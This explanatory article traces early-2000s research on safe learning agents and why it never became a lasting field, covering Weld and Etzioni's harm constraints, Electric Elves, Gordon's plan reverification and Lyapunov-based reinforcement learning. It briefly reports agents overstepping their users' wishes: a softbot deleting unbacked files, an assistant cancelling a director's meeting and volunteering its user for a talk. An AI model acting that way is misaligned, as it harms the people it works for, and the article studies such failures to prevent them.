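# Why early-2000s research on safe learning agents did not become a lasting field

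## What was safe learning agent research in the early 2000s?

Safe learning agent research was a small area of artificial intelligence that aimed to guarantee that software and robots would stay within set limits even if they kept learning after release. Most of the researchers worked in the United States, at the Naval Research Laboratory, NASA and a handful of universities, and they were most active in the first years of the 2000s. Designers cannot foresee every circumstance a machine will meet, so the machine needs some ability to change its own plans. Once it has changed them, however, the designer's earlier checks no longer apply. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) gave the example of antivirus programs that evolve better ways of fighting viruses and must be kept from evolving virus-like behaviour themselves.

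### Basic terms

An agent is software or a robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a program that detects a disk filling up and decides which files to compress. A learning agent also changes its behaviour through experience. For example, a planetary rover might revise its driving plan after a wheel jams. A safe learning agent does this while staying within stated safety limits.

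Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated property, for example that two rovers' plans can never leave each waiting for the other. Model checking is a kind of formal verification that searches every reachable state of a finite model and either confirms that the property holds or gives a counterexample. Gordon cites a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes in which a model checker found an error that would have made the vibrations worse. The computing time needed for model checking grows exponentially with the number of agents in the model.

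Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A program might learn to balance a pole by trying different pushes and collecting a point for every second the pole stays up. In a simulation errors are harmless, but on a real aircraft or robot they can be expensive or fatal.

### The 1994 call to arms

Much of the early work on agents responds to a single conference paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The paper's own examples are more mundane. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody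 had backed up. Both machines follow their orders but do damage that any sensible person would have avoided.

Weld and Etzioni asked how to formalise harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation, how it should resolve a conflict between its goal and the need to avoid harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself.

For the first question they considered giving the agent a utility function, a numerical ranking of states of the world, and decided against it, because an agent in search of the best plan may have to examine all of them. They also rejected a full logical proof of harmlessness before each action as too slow. Their alternative was a deliberately weak language with two kinds of constraint. The stronger, `dont-disturb`, names a condition C that the agent must never make false. In their notation W₀ is the description of the world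 at the start, Wⱼ the description after the plan's j-th action, and θ any way of filling in the variables in C with particular objects. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so whatever held at the start must still hold after every step. The agent is responsible only for new violations. If a file that should be private is already readable when the agent starts work, the agent doesn't have to fix it. It also follows that no set of `dont-disturb` constraints can contradict itself, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

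The test itself takes place while the planner is building a plan. Before it adds an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. Suppose the user has forbidden the deletion of files that are not on backup tape, and the planner is considering a command to delete paper.tex. The comparison yields the condition "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner then has four possible repairs:

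- *Disavow*: keep the action if its effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, since the file exists.
- *Confront*: if the effect occurs only under certain circumstances, add a subgoal that rules those circumstances out. Deletion is unconditional, so this fails too.
- *Evade*: make sure that the dangerous condition is false once the action is over, in this case by copying the file to tape.
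- *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each comparison takes little computation, and the amount grows with the product of the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and the number in the constraint. The constraints' effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Weld and Etzioni conceded that a planner with fewer permitted actions may finish sooner, search much deeper or never halt.

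They answered the third question with a strict ranking. `Dont-disturb` outranks the user's order, and the order outranks `restore`, a weaker constraint that requires only that the agent undo its changes by the end, for example by recompressing the files it opened. This can fail because the planner does not go back to look for another action if the one it picked has side effects that cannot be undone. However, most actions were easy to reverse in the software and kitchen settings they had examined.

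The fourth question stayed largely open. An agent that polices humans does not know what they are trying to do, might tidy up around someone who is still working, and could spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Weld and Etzioni also left open how to limit the use of resources and how to handle trade-offs without heavy computation. The most serious gap was their assumption that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely, that nothing else changes that world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect. The agent also does not learn, so the planner can rely on the same descriptions of its actions throughout.

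### How uncertainty changes the problem

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California addressed uncertainty in a 2001 paper subtitled "A response to the call to arms". Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe incorporated and extended it in a longer article, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Their test case was Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch for their own research group. Each assistant was called Friday. A Friday often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended, and the user might not answer when asked.

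The first version learned from its users. It recorded what they chose and whether they wanted it to make such choices alone in future, and derived rules from the answers. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and it volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, by correctly applying a rule it had learned. These harms were small, but unlike Weld and Etzioni's examples, they came from learning in daily use.

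Scerri and colleagues replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each. The agent used this model to compute a policy, which specifies an action for every state. A wrongful cancellation now carried a large penalty, so the agent would ask its user before cancelling. Users could also forbid states or actions outright, and some forbade rescheduling into the lunch hour.

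When outcomes are uncertain, a constraint can no longer refer to one known sequence of events. Scerri and colleagues therefore defined a constraint as the requirement that an agent starting in state sᵢ and following policy P has zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden state s_f.

Pr(sᵢ →* s_f | P) = 0

For a required state the probability must be 1. An action that might lead to a forbidden state is also forbidden, and a state is forbidden if every action in it is. The algorithm ranks actions first by whether they could break a prohibition, then by how many requirements they meet, and only then by expected reward, so no amount of reward can outweigh a possible violation. The article proves that an agent following the resulting policy breaks a prohibition with probability zero if and only if the algorithm has marked its starting state as safe.

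That guarantee is strong, but it holds only within the model. The calculation considers which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. A poor estimate of the probabilities therefore does not weaken the guarantee, but an outcome the designers left out can void it. The rule is also strict, because it excludes an action with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a forbidden state as firmly as one that is likely to lead there. In a world where almost anything could go wrong, an agent would soon have no permitted actions left.

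The method was practical in an office. Ten safety constraints collected from the users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the meeting model and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%. About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and the system monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, but they were judging their own system in their own laboratory. The improvement also came from taking decisions away from the learned rules, so it is better evidence for planning under constraints than for safe learning.

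### Three groups and three meanings of "safe"

The first group applied formal methods, the mathematical techniques of software verification, to agents. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) had already studied rules that designers fix in advance so that many programs or mobile robots can share a space successfully. Gordon, at the Naval Research Laboratory, added learning and presented her work as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call. Her agents verify their plans again after a change that might have broken a required property. She calls a way of learning "safe" for a class of properties if every such property that held before the change still holds after it. The user chooses the properties. Asimov's law is too general to test, so somebody has to turn it into something like "Never delete a user's file". Learning was only one of this group's interests.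 *Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems* (Rash, Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues), the proceedings of its first NASA workshop, has six topical sections, one of which covers adaptive agents.

Safe reinforcement learning came out of a different tradition, control engineering. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) let an agent learn how to switch between several controllers. Engineers had designed these controllers beforehand, using a mathematical measure of the system's distance from a desired condition, so that any pattern of switching would be safe. "Safe" here refers to the physical behaviour of the controlled system, for instance that it stays within its operating range. The guarantee holds however well or badly the agent has learned to choose. The agent therefore doesn't have to check what it has learned, as Gordon's may, because none of its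 options are dangerous.

NASA researchers studied learning algorithms for controllers that could keep an aircraft or spacecraft flying when conditions changed in ways nobody had planned for. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, at two NASA research centres, argued that such controllers must first be proven "highly safe and reliable". This required rigorous verification and validation (V&V), the engineering work of showing that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose, with evidence that would satisfy whoever certifies the software for flight. An overview of the Intelligent Systems Division at NASA Ames Research Center lists V&V of neural-network controllers with Java PathFinder, a model checker for ordinary programs, under the single heading of robust software engineering. NASA treated learning systems as software that was especially hard to certify. In *Closing the Certification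 Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) wrote that control systems with learning algorithms had still not been deployed commercially, and gave certification as the reason.

Because of these differences, a success in one group was not automatically progress for the others. Gordon's method needs a plan with a finite number of states to search, and a neural network that continuously adjusts an aircraft's controls has no such plan. Perkins and Barto's method needs engineers who understand the physical system well enough to design safe controllers for it, so it is little help with a softbot that deletes files.

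### Timeline, 1994 to 2008

The groups had some contact. In spring 2002 AAAI, the main American AI society, held a symposium called *Safe Learning Agents*, whose contents list includes both Lyapunov design and adjustable autonomy. The formal methods group had its own workshops, FAABS, at NASA's Goddard centre (listed in the computer science bibliography dblp). Tambe's line of work continued with *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham, Bowring and colleagues, 2007), which applied Asimov's first two laws to mixed teams of humans and agents with imperfect information.

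| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Weld and Etzioni issue their call to arms |
| 1995 | Shoham and Tennenholtz publish on social laws for agents |
| 2000 | First FAABS workshop, 5–7 April; Electric Elves enters daily use in June; Gordon publishes on adaptive agents |
| 2001 | Pynadath and Tambe respond to the call to arms |
| 2002 | *Safe Learning Agents* symposium in spring; second FAABS workshop, 29–31 October; articles by Scerri and colleagues and, in December, Perkins and Barto |
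| 2004 | Third FAABS workshop, 26–27 April |
| 2007 | The paper by Schurr and colleagues appears, after a 2006 workshop |
| 2008 | Jacklin describes the certification gap in August |

### Five tests of a lasting field

Researchers can work on similar problems for years without forming a field, and a field can dissolve while its methods stay in use elsewhere under another name. A list of publications does not show whether a field existed, but five tests help to tell these cases apart.

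Meetings are recurring if people come back to the same event and it continues after its organisers change. Dedicated funding is money that a sponsor sets aside for the subject itself, rather than money for aircraft or office software that happens to pay for some safety work. The test of new entrants is whether students and outsiders take up the problem or the same few people keep returning to it.

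Cumulative citation requires later work to build on earlier work, including work from neighbouring groups, and the record up to 2007 is mixed. Schurr and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, and Pynadath and Tambe, reaching back thirteen years. But Tambe co-wrote both the Schurr paper and the paper with Pynadath, and the Schurr paper cites neither Perkins and Barto nor NASA's work on learning flight controllers.

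The last test is whether the work had a shared name, which helps newcomers find the literature and sponsors describe what they are paying for. One group wrote about "Asimovian" agents, another about safe reinforcement learning, and the third about certifying adaptive flight control software. A student who searched for one of these terms in 2008 could easily have missed the other two groups' work.

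## How could an agent's plan stay proven safe after learning?

Gordon's agents check their plans again after learning, a step she called reverification. She aimed to make it fast enough to run in the field. Part of the solution came from her earlier conference paper, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon, 1998), which introduced the idea of learning steps that can never break a property the plan already has. An agent that uses only these steps does not need to reverify its plan. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* applied the idea to agents that run indefinitely and added quick checks for learning steps without this guarantee.

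### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon explains the method with an imaginary mission like NASA's Pathfinder landing on Mars, but with two rovers. A far rover (F) collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover (I), which carries them to the lander (L). The lander sends data to Earth.

Each of the three agents has a finite-state plan, meaning a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The far rover is collecting or delivering, the intermediary is receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, receiving or pausing. The plan lists the actions the agent may take in each state. The intermediary can only deliver in its delivering state, while the lander can transmit or pause in its transmitting state. The next state depends on the agent's own action and on what the others do. For example, if the far rover collects while the intermediary is delivering, the far rover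 stays in its collecting state. The plan does not specify how an agent picks among its permitted actions, so a proof about the plan covers every choice the agent could make.

To check the whole mission, a computer combines the three plans into a joint plan. A joint state consists of one state from each agent, so this plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. A joint action consists of one action from each agent. A property holds for the joint plan if it is true of every infinite sequence of joint actions that the plan permits.

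Gordon concentrated on two classes of property. An invariance property has the form

□¬p

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the formula reads "p never happens". In the example, the intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth. In symbols this is □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit), with ∧ for "and".

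A response property has the form

□(p → ◇q)

where ◇ means "eventually". It reads "every p is eventually followed by q", and Gordon calls p the trigger and q the response. In the example, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive: □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive).

The three plans have only seven states between them, but Gordon doubted that most readers could tell from the diagrams whether the mission has these two properties. Her model checker found that it has both. For an invariance property, the program checks whether any joint action that the agents can reach from a starting state is forbidden. Response properties are harder to check because a single action cannot violate them. The program has to look for a way the mission could run forever with a trigger still unanswered. Because the plan has finitely many states, any endless run must eventually loop, so the program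 searches for reachable loops in which a trigger stays unanswered.

### From first verification to repair

The whole procedure has five steps, and the agents repeat the last three for as long as they are in service.

1. A human engineer writes the plans, or an evolutionary program breeds them in a simulation. A model checker then verifies them, and the designers repair them until they pass.
2. The designers deploy the agents.
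3. When conditions change, an agent learns by altering its plan.
4. One of the agents reverifies the altered plan.
5. If a property no longer holds, the check produces a counterexample. The agents use it to repair the plan or to choose a different alteration.

Gordon assumed evolutionary learning, in which a program makes small random changes to a plan and keeps those that improve its performance. Her software stored each plan as a table with a row for every state and a column for every joint action. Each entry gives the next state, or 0 if the plan does not permit that action in that state. A learning step changes one entry. Before deployment, the program can evolve a large population of plans, but a deployed agent has a single plan and changes it a little at a time. Gordon noted that these small changes suit an environment that shifts gradually but not one that changes radically.

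The agents can organise their plans in two ways, and the choice greatly affects what can be guaranteed. They may all follow one joint plan, which the agent with the most computing power (the lander, in this mission) alters, checks and sends to the others. Alternatively, each agent keeps and alters its own plan, and the lander rebuilds the joint plan whenever it has to check a property of the whole team.

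Most of the paper is about the fourth step. Model checkers were already good at verifying a finished design, where an engineer can leave the program running overnight. But an agent in the middle of a mission may need an answer before it can safely do anything else.

### Changes that need no new check

Suppose that the lander's transmitter breaks. The lander can respond by deleting "transmit" from the actions it may take, and Gordon proves that it needs no reverification afterwards. Write S for the old plan, S′ for the new one, and L(S) for the set of all action sequences that S permits. Deleting an action or a transition between states cannot create a sequence that was not there before, so

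L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

which means that every sequence the new plan permits was already in the old plan. If all the old sequences had the property, all the new ones have it too. The argument works for any property of action sequences that temporal logic can express, and for a plan of any size.

Deletions preserve response properties, which require every trigger to be followed by a response. Cutting the path between a trigger and its response does not leave a trigger without a response, because the deletion removes the entire sequence that ran along that path, including the trigger. Every sequence that remains was in the old plan, where each trigger had its response.

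A plan that permits no sequences satisfies every property but is useless, much like the idle agent that satisfies all of Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraints. Gordon therefore required the learner to check that a new plan still permits at least one sequence, and reported that efficient methods for this check were still under development.

When an agent adds behaviour, the inclusion reverses to L(S) ⊆ L(S′), and nobody has checked the additional sequences. An invariance property fails if the agent adds a transition that allows the forbidden action in a state it can reach. A response property can fail even if every action was already in the plan. For example, a plan may satisfy "every a is eventually followed by d" by moving the agent after a to another state, where d follows. If the agent learns to stay in the same state after a, it can repeat a forever and never reach d.

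Many useful changes to a plan move a rule from one place to another. For instance, if the intermediary gets stuck at the lander, it might adopt a temporary plan that keeps it in its delivering state. Gordon shows that moving a rule preserves invariance properties as long as it makes no new state or action reachable. However, it can break response properties by creating an endless loop.

| Change to the plan | "p never happens", shared joint plan | "p never happens", separate plans | "Every p is eventually followed by q" |
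|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its rule | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Add a transition or widen its rule | Check | Check | Check |
| Redirect an action along a transition that already exists | Safe | Check | Check |
| Redirect an action so that the agent stays in its current state | Safe | Check | Check |
| Redirect an action along a new transition to another state | Check | Check | Check |

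The difference between shared and separate plans comes from how the agents depend on each other. In the original mission, if the lander transmits while the intermediary is receiving, the lander next moves to its receiving state. If it instead learns to stay in its transmitting state, nothing new becomes reachable in its own plan. In the joint plan, however, the intermediary may meanwhile have moved to its delivering state, where it can only deliver. The lander can still transmit, so the two can now do what the invariance property forbids.

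Gordon also cites a 1991 newspaper report of a real case in which a local adaptation went wrong. During a power shortage in New York, the telephone company AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. The resulting overload cut off AT&T's power and brought down its regional network. The failure spread to communications across the country and to air traffic control. People made that decision, but Gordon expected software agents to make more such decisions in future.

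Her strongest result therefore covers the least ambitious kind of learning, in which an agent only removes options from its plan. Such an agent does not need to reverify the plan, whether it works alone or in a team. But learning often means finding something new to do, and the agent must then reverify its plan.

### Checking only what changed

Gordon's quickest checks deal with one kind of addition, widening the rule on an existing transition. Suppose designers have verified that a plan never uses the forbidden action e. The plan lets an agent go from state 1 to state 2 by taking action a, and the agent now widens that rule to "a or c". A full check would compare every action in the new plan (a, b, c and d) with e. But the agent could already reach state 2, so the original check covered everything that can happen from there. Only c is new, so the agent needs to establish only that c is not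 e.

The saving grows with the size of the team. If there are n agents with k states each and m joint actions, the worst case for full reverification of an invariance property takes time proportional to

kⁿ × m

The quick check takes time proportional to the number of newly permitted actions multiplied by the number of forbidden ones. This product does not depend on k or n, so larger plans do not slow the check down. The check is also exact, since it passes a change if and only if the new plan has the property.

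For response properties, the quick check depends on which actions the old rule allowed. Suppose the property is "every a is eventually followed by d", and the rule on one transition permits only d. That d may be the required response to an earlier a. If the agent widens the rule to "d or c", it can take c instead and might never take d later. The check therefore accepts a new action on such a transition only if that action is also a response. On any other transition, the old rule already let the agent pass without responding, so the plan must have provided the response elsewhere, and adding an action there does no harm unless it is a new trigger (a in this example). The check rejects new triggers on both kinds of transition.

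These tests never accept a change that breaks the property, but they sometimes reject a harmless one. They don't cover the rest of the plan, so they can't establish whether a trigger could have come earlier or whether another d is certain to come later. They also reject a new trigger even when the existing plan would have produced the required response.

Gordon needed a more general method for the remaining cases, such as a new transition or agents with separate plans. Because a change affects only what can happen from that point on, the program starts at the joint states where the change applies, provided the previous check reached them. It takes the altered action first, then searches everything that can follow. This works for properties that concern later events, and for invariance properties, where the order of events doesn't matter. It does not work for a property such as "every q comes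 after some p". In the worst case it also takes as long as a full search, because everything in the plan may follow the change.

Other researchers had already worked on rechecking software after programmers edited it. Gordon cites a 1994 incremental model checker by Oleg Sokolsky and Scott Smolka, but notes that it could not handle a team in which one agent's learning changes the behaviour of the whole team. She considered her combination of learning and verification methods new, but not the methods themselves.

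### How much time the shortcuts saved

To measure the savings, Gordon generated random plans for three agents with 12 joint actions and either 25 or 45 states per agent. She tested five invariance and five response properties with six runs each, so every algorithm had 30 runs at each size. She always gave the algorithms she was comparing the same plans. In the experiment on widened rules, the agents shared one joint plan, and the learning step allowed one more action on an existing transition.

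Doubling the number of agents squares the number of joint states, so a faster computer can handle only a slightly larger team. Three agents with 25 states each have 25³ = 15,625 joint states, and three with 45 states each have 45³ = 91,125. At 12 actions per joint state, a table for the 45-state agents has over a million entries. Six of those agents would have 45⁶, or about 8.3 billion, joint states. Specialists had found ways to compress the search, and one group had checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states. Gordon noted that many of these techniques worked only for certain systems, that few were fully automatic, and that nobody had designed them for rechecking a plan after learning.

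The average computing times, on a workstation of the period, were as follows.

| Property and method | 25 states per agent | 45 states per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance, full reverification | 0.0235 s | 0.205 s |
| Invariance, quick check of the new action | 0.000001 s | 0.000002 s |
| Response, full reverification | 96.6 s | 2,871 s |
| Response, search onwards from the change | 94.7 s | 2,424 s |
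| Response, quick check of the new action | 0.000007 s | 0.000006 s |

For invariance properties at 45 states, the quick check was about 100,000 times as fast as full reverification. It is also exact, so this is a clear success, although full reverification took only a fifth of a second. For response properties, full reverification took almost 48 minutes on average, while the quick check took six millionths of a second, making it nearly half a billion times as fast.

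That figure can mislead because the two programs did different jobs. The full search looked for every violation in the plan and found an average of 12,553 per run at 45 states, each of which required an additional search. The quick check returned a single verdict. An agent that only needs to know whether a change is safe could stop a full search at the first violation, which would probably have taken far less than 48 minutes in the runs that contained one. Gordon did not report times for that version.

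In this experiment, the general method saved only about 2% for response properties at 25 states and 16% at 45, and the difference from full reverification was not statistically significant at the 1% level. The very large speedup therefore applied only to one type of change in one shared plan. An agent that added a new transition, or a team with separate plans, could not use the quick check for response properties.

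The quick check also flagged many errors that did not exist. Gordon reports that 33% of its predictions were wrong for plans with 25 states and 50% for plans with 45. The check rejected the change in about 22 of the 30 runs at each size. If her percentages refer to all 30 runs, 10 of those rejections were mistaken at 25 states and 15 at 45, which is roughly two out of three for the larger plans.

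Gordon argued that the speed made up for this, because an agent could test a long series of alternatives in less time than a full search needs for one. That is reasonable if many different changes would serve the agent's purpose. It helps less if the agent needs a specific new action to deal with a fault, since a quick check that rejects the action once will reject it every time. She also suggested handing rejected changes to the slower search, which would remove the false errors and still save time whenever the quick check succeeds. At the rejection rate in her experiment, however, the agent would have needed the slower search about three times out of four, and that search averaged 40 minutes at 45 states.

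The test plans were also artificial. They were random tables from which Gordon removed all the triggers so that the response properties held at the outset. Plans for a real mission have more structure, which could raise or lower the false error rate. Gordon also built two small applications. In one, the rovers and the lander evolved separate plans, and she reports significant speedups. In the other, two agents played a board game while one of them evolved its strategy, and reverification checked for one kind of cyclic behaviour on the board. These applications are some evidence that the method could carry over to other kinds of property, but neither was a deployed system.

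### What the method could not handle

Gordon names three major gaps. Her plans could not be stochastic, so they could not represent an action that succeeds nine times out of ten. Her response properties could not include deadlines, so "the lander eventually receives the samples" would be true even if it took ten years. She also left out plan repair, the fifth step of her own procedure. If reverification failed, the agent could try a different change, but the paper has no method for fixing the plan. Gordon also did not know whether, for an agent making several changes at once, it would be faster to check them one by one or reverify from scratch.

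Electric Elves could plan with probabilities, but neither system combined learning, uncertainty and proof.

Gordon's proofs also assume a simplified world in which agents take turns learning and either observe each other's actions correctly or communicate them. The properties concern actions, not their effects. A model checker can prove that a rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting, but it can't prove that a delivery will leave the lander undamaged unless the plan includes the relevant physics. Gordon listed translating Asimov's laws into testable properties as future work.

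According to Gordon's CV (Spears, 2009, under her later name), the paper received the Naval Research Laboratory's publication award in 2001. She left the laboratory for the University of Wyoming the same year. She and K. Kiriakidis had already begun to apply reverification to supervisory control, in which one program restricts what other machines may do and must itself change when those machines change. The CV lists a 2004 journal article with Kiriakidis on reconfigurable robot teams and a 2006 chapter, *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents*, in a book she co-edited on formal methods for agents. The chapter brought the subject to readers outside machine learning six years after the original article.

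The practical problem remains, although most learning systems are now neural networks, which have no table of states to search. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, note that a full re-evaluation after each update is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or requires data that is no longer available. Their solution, like Gordon's safe learning steps, is to settle the matter in advance. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters θ, which training adjusts. They compute a region T around the current parameters such that

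for every θ′ in T, the expected value of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ

Here x is an input, y the correct answer, φ a score for bad behaviour and δ the highest acceptable average score. If training pushes the parameters outside T, the program moves them back in. Gordon restricted the kind of change an agent could make, whereas this method restricts how far the parameters can move. The familiar trivial solution is a region that contains only the current parameters, which is safe but rules out learning, so the program looks for the largest region it can certify.

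Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply this to reinforcement learning. Given a function that marks which actions are unsafe in which states, their method guarantees that an agent will still choose safe actions in its original task after adapting to a new one. In tests in two small grid worlds, agents trained with methods that only discourage large changes forgot the safety constraints, while the certified agents kept them. The guarantee does not extend to the new task, where the agent may meet unmarked dangers. More broadly, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn, verify and refine their own models of the world in one continuous loop.

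## What did early safe reinforcement learning guarantee?

A robot arm can stand at any angle and move at any speed, so it has infinitely many states and a model checker cannot search them all. Perkins and Barto note that for such systems even a simple question, such as whether the arm will always stay within a given region, is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it in every case. They avoided the problem by letting the agent use only controllers that engineers had analysed in advance. Other researchers didn't restrict the agent's actions but changed its learning goal so that it would give up some reward to avoid bad results. These methods required less knowledge of the machine but gave weaker guarantees, especially while the agent was still learning.

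### Learning to switch between safe controllers

A controller is a fixed rule that sets, for example, a motor's torque (its turning force) according to the machine's position and speed. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proposed combining reinforcement learning with controllers based on Lyapunov functions. The idea shared the programme of AAAI's 2002 symposium with a paper called *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*

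A Lyapunov function gives every state a number L that measures its distance from a desired condition. For a ball rolling across a flat floor, the ball's energy of motion will do, since friction reduces it until the ball stops. The designer chooses a target region and builds several controllers. From any state outside the target, each of them must either bring the system into the target within one time step or lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ. Perkins and Barto prove that the system then reaches the target within

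⌈L(s) / Δ⌉ steps

where s is the starting state and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose L is 10 at the start and every controller lowers it by at least 0.5 per step. After 20 steps outside the target, L would have fallen to 0 or below. But L is positive everywhere outside the target, so the system must have arrived by then. The deadline holds even if the agent switches controllers at random. Since L is lower after every step, the system also stays among the states where L is at most 10, which can serve as a safety limit.

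Random disturbances rule out a firm deadline. For these systems Perkins and Barto prove a weaker theorem, which assumes that L never exceeds some ceiling U and that every step has at least a fixed chance r of lowering L by Δ. A streak of n = ⌈U / Δ⌉ successful steps always reaches the target. After m blocks of n steps each,

Pr(target not yet reached) ≤ (1 − rⁿ)ᵐ

The bound shrinks towards zero, so the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but this can take a long time. With a ceiling of 10 and steps of 0.5, n is 20. If r is 0.9, the bound is still about 27% after 200 steps. If r is 0.1, a streak has a guaranteed chance of only 1 in 10²⁰, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee over any realistic period. A real system may do far better than the bound.

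The first four of their ten experiments used a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. The motor's torque is at most 0.225, on a scale where gravity's pull reaches 1, so it must swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½v²

where θ is the angle from upright and v the speed of rotation. E is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it balances upright, so L = 2 − E measures the energy still missing. The motor adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction of the swing. Perkins and Barto built one controller that does this at full torque and another that does it at half torque. Once E reaches 2, the motor stops pushing and the pendulum coasts to the top. E never exceeds 2, so the agent cannot build up speeds that might damage the equipment.

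The experiment compared this agent with three others that had less built-in knowledge. Each agent had 25 separate runs of 20,000 learning trials. A test trial without learning or random exploration followed each learning trial. The program stopped any trial that lasted 900 seconds.

| Controllers the agent could use | Reached the goal, first ten tests | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
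|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, without the coasting rule | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Timed out |

Only the restricted agent reached the goal in every trial. The agent in the second row had the same two safe controllers but could also use others, and some of its tests timed out. Safe options therefore protect the system only if the agent has no unsafe ones. The restricted agent ended up about 12% slower than the least restricted one, because the fastest way to build up energy includes braking hard near the end of a swing to turn the pendulum round quickly, and braking briefly removes energy. Learning still helped the restricted agent,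 which eventually needed almost four seconds less than the 24.8 seconds it takes to reach the goal by pushing at full torque throughout.

Two more experiments added random disturbances, and the agent had to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. In its first ten tests, an agent with purpose-built controllers spent an average of 287 seconds outside that range, compared with 925 for an agent with constant torques. In the last hundred tests, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, so here the built-in knowledge did not hurt long-term performance. The formal guarantee barely distinguished the two agents, because the disturbances alone would eventually push any pendulum back into the range.

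The last four experiments used a simulated arm with three joints. Perkins and Barto made four ordinary controllers safe by using each one only while it lowered L fast enough, and otherwise switching to a standard controller that always did. They scored each trial by combining the arm's distance from the target position with the effort of its motors, so lower scores were better. Without disturbances, the restricted agent's average test score fell from 445 early on to 320 at the end, while the unrestricted agent's fell from 2,219 to 284. The standard controller alone scored 434. The worst single test score was 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it, and random disturbances hardly changed this contrast. The restriction therefore made the final average slightly worse but the worst case about a hundred times better.

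Perkins and Barto's method required the designer to know the equations of motion and to supply a Lyapunov function and a set of controllers that lower it. Energy was an obvious Lyapunov function for the pendulum, and a standard design method for linear systems produced one for the arm, but Perkins and Barto conceded that finding one might not be easy. The method suits tasks such as reaching a position, holding it or following a path. The proofs carry over to a real machine only if it behaves enough like the equations, and all ten experiments were simulations.

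### Making the agent cautious

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the average total reward over many runs, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy with an excellent average may still end in disaster once in a hundred runs. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" and proposed judging a policy by its worst possible result. He adapted Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(i, u) of the return from taking action u in state i and corrects it after each experience. In the worst-case version, the correct values satisfy

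Q(i, u) = g(i, u) + γ × minⱼ maxᵤ′ Q(j, u′)

where g is the immediate reward, γ the discount on later rewards and j any state that could come next. The agent assumes that the worst possible next state will follow and that it will then take its best action. As with the forbidden states in Electric Elves, only the possibility of an outcome counts, however unlikely it is.

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed how restrictive this is. They simulated a share whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash as it went higher. There was always some chance of a fall, so the worst-case policy never bought the share. Their alternative was an adjustable degree of caution, κ, between −1 and 1. After each step the program calculates d, the difference between the result and its previous estimate, and multiplies it by a factor before correcting the estimate:

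- if the result was better than expected, the factor is 1 − κ
- if the result was worse than expected, the factor is 1 + κ

At κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At κ = 0.5 the factors are 0.5 and 1.5, so bad surprises count three times as much as good ones. As κ approaches 1, the policy approaches the worst-case one. In the share example, the agent at κ = 0.9 bought shares in only five of the situations it could face. Neuneier and Mihatsch simulated 10,000 investment histories from a point where a crash was likely, at κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The more cautious policies had fewer losses, and the gains did not differ significantly.

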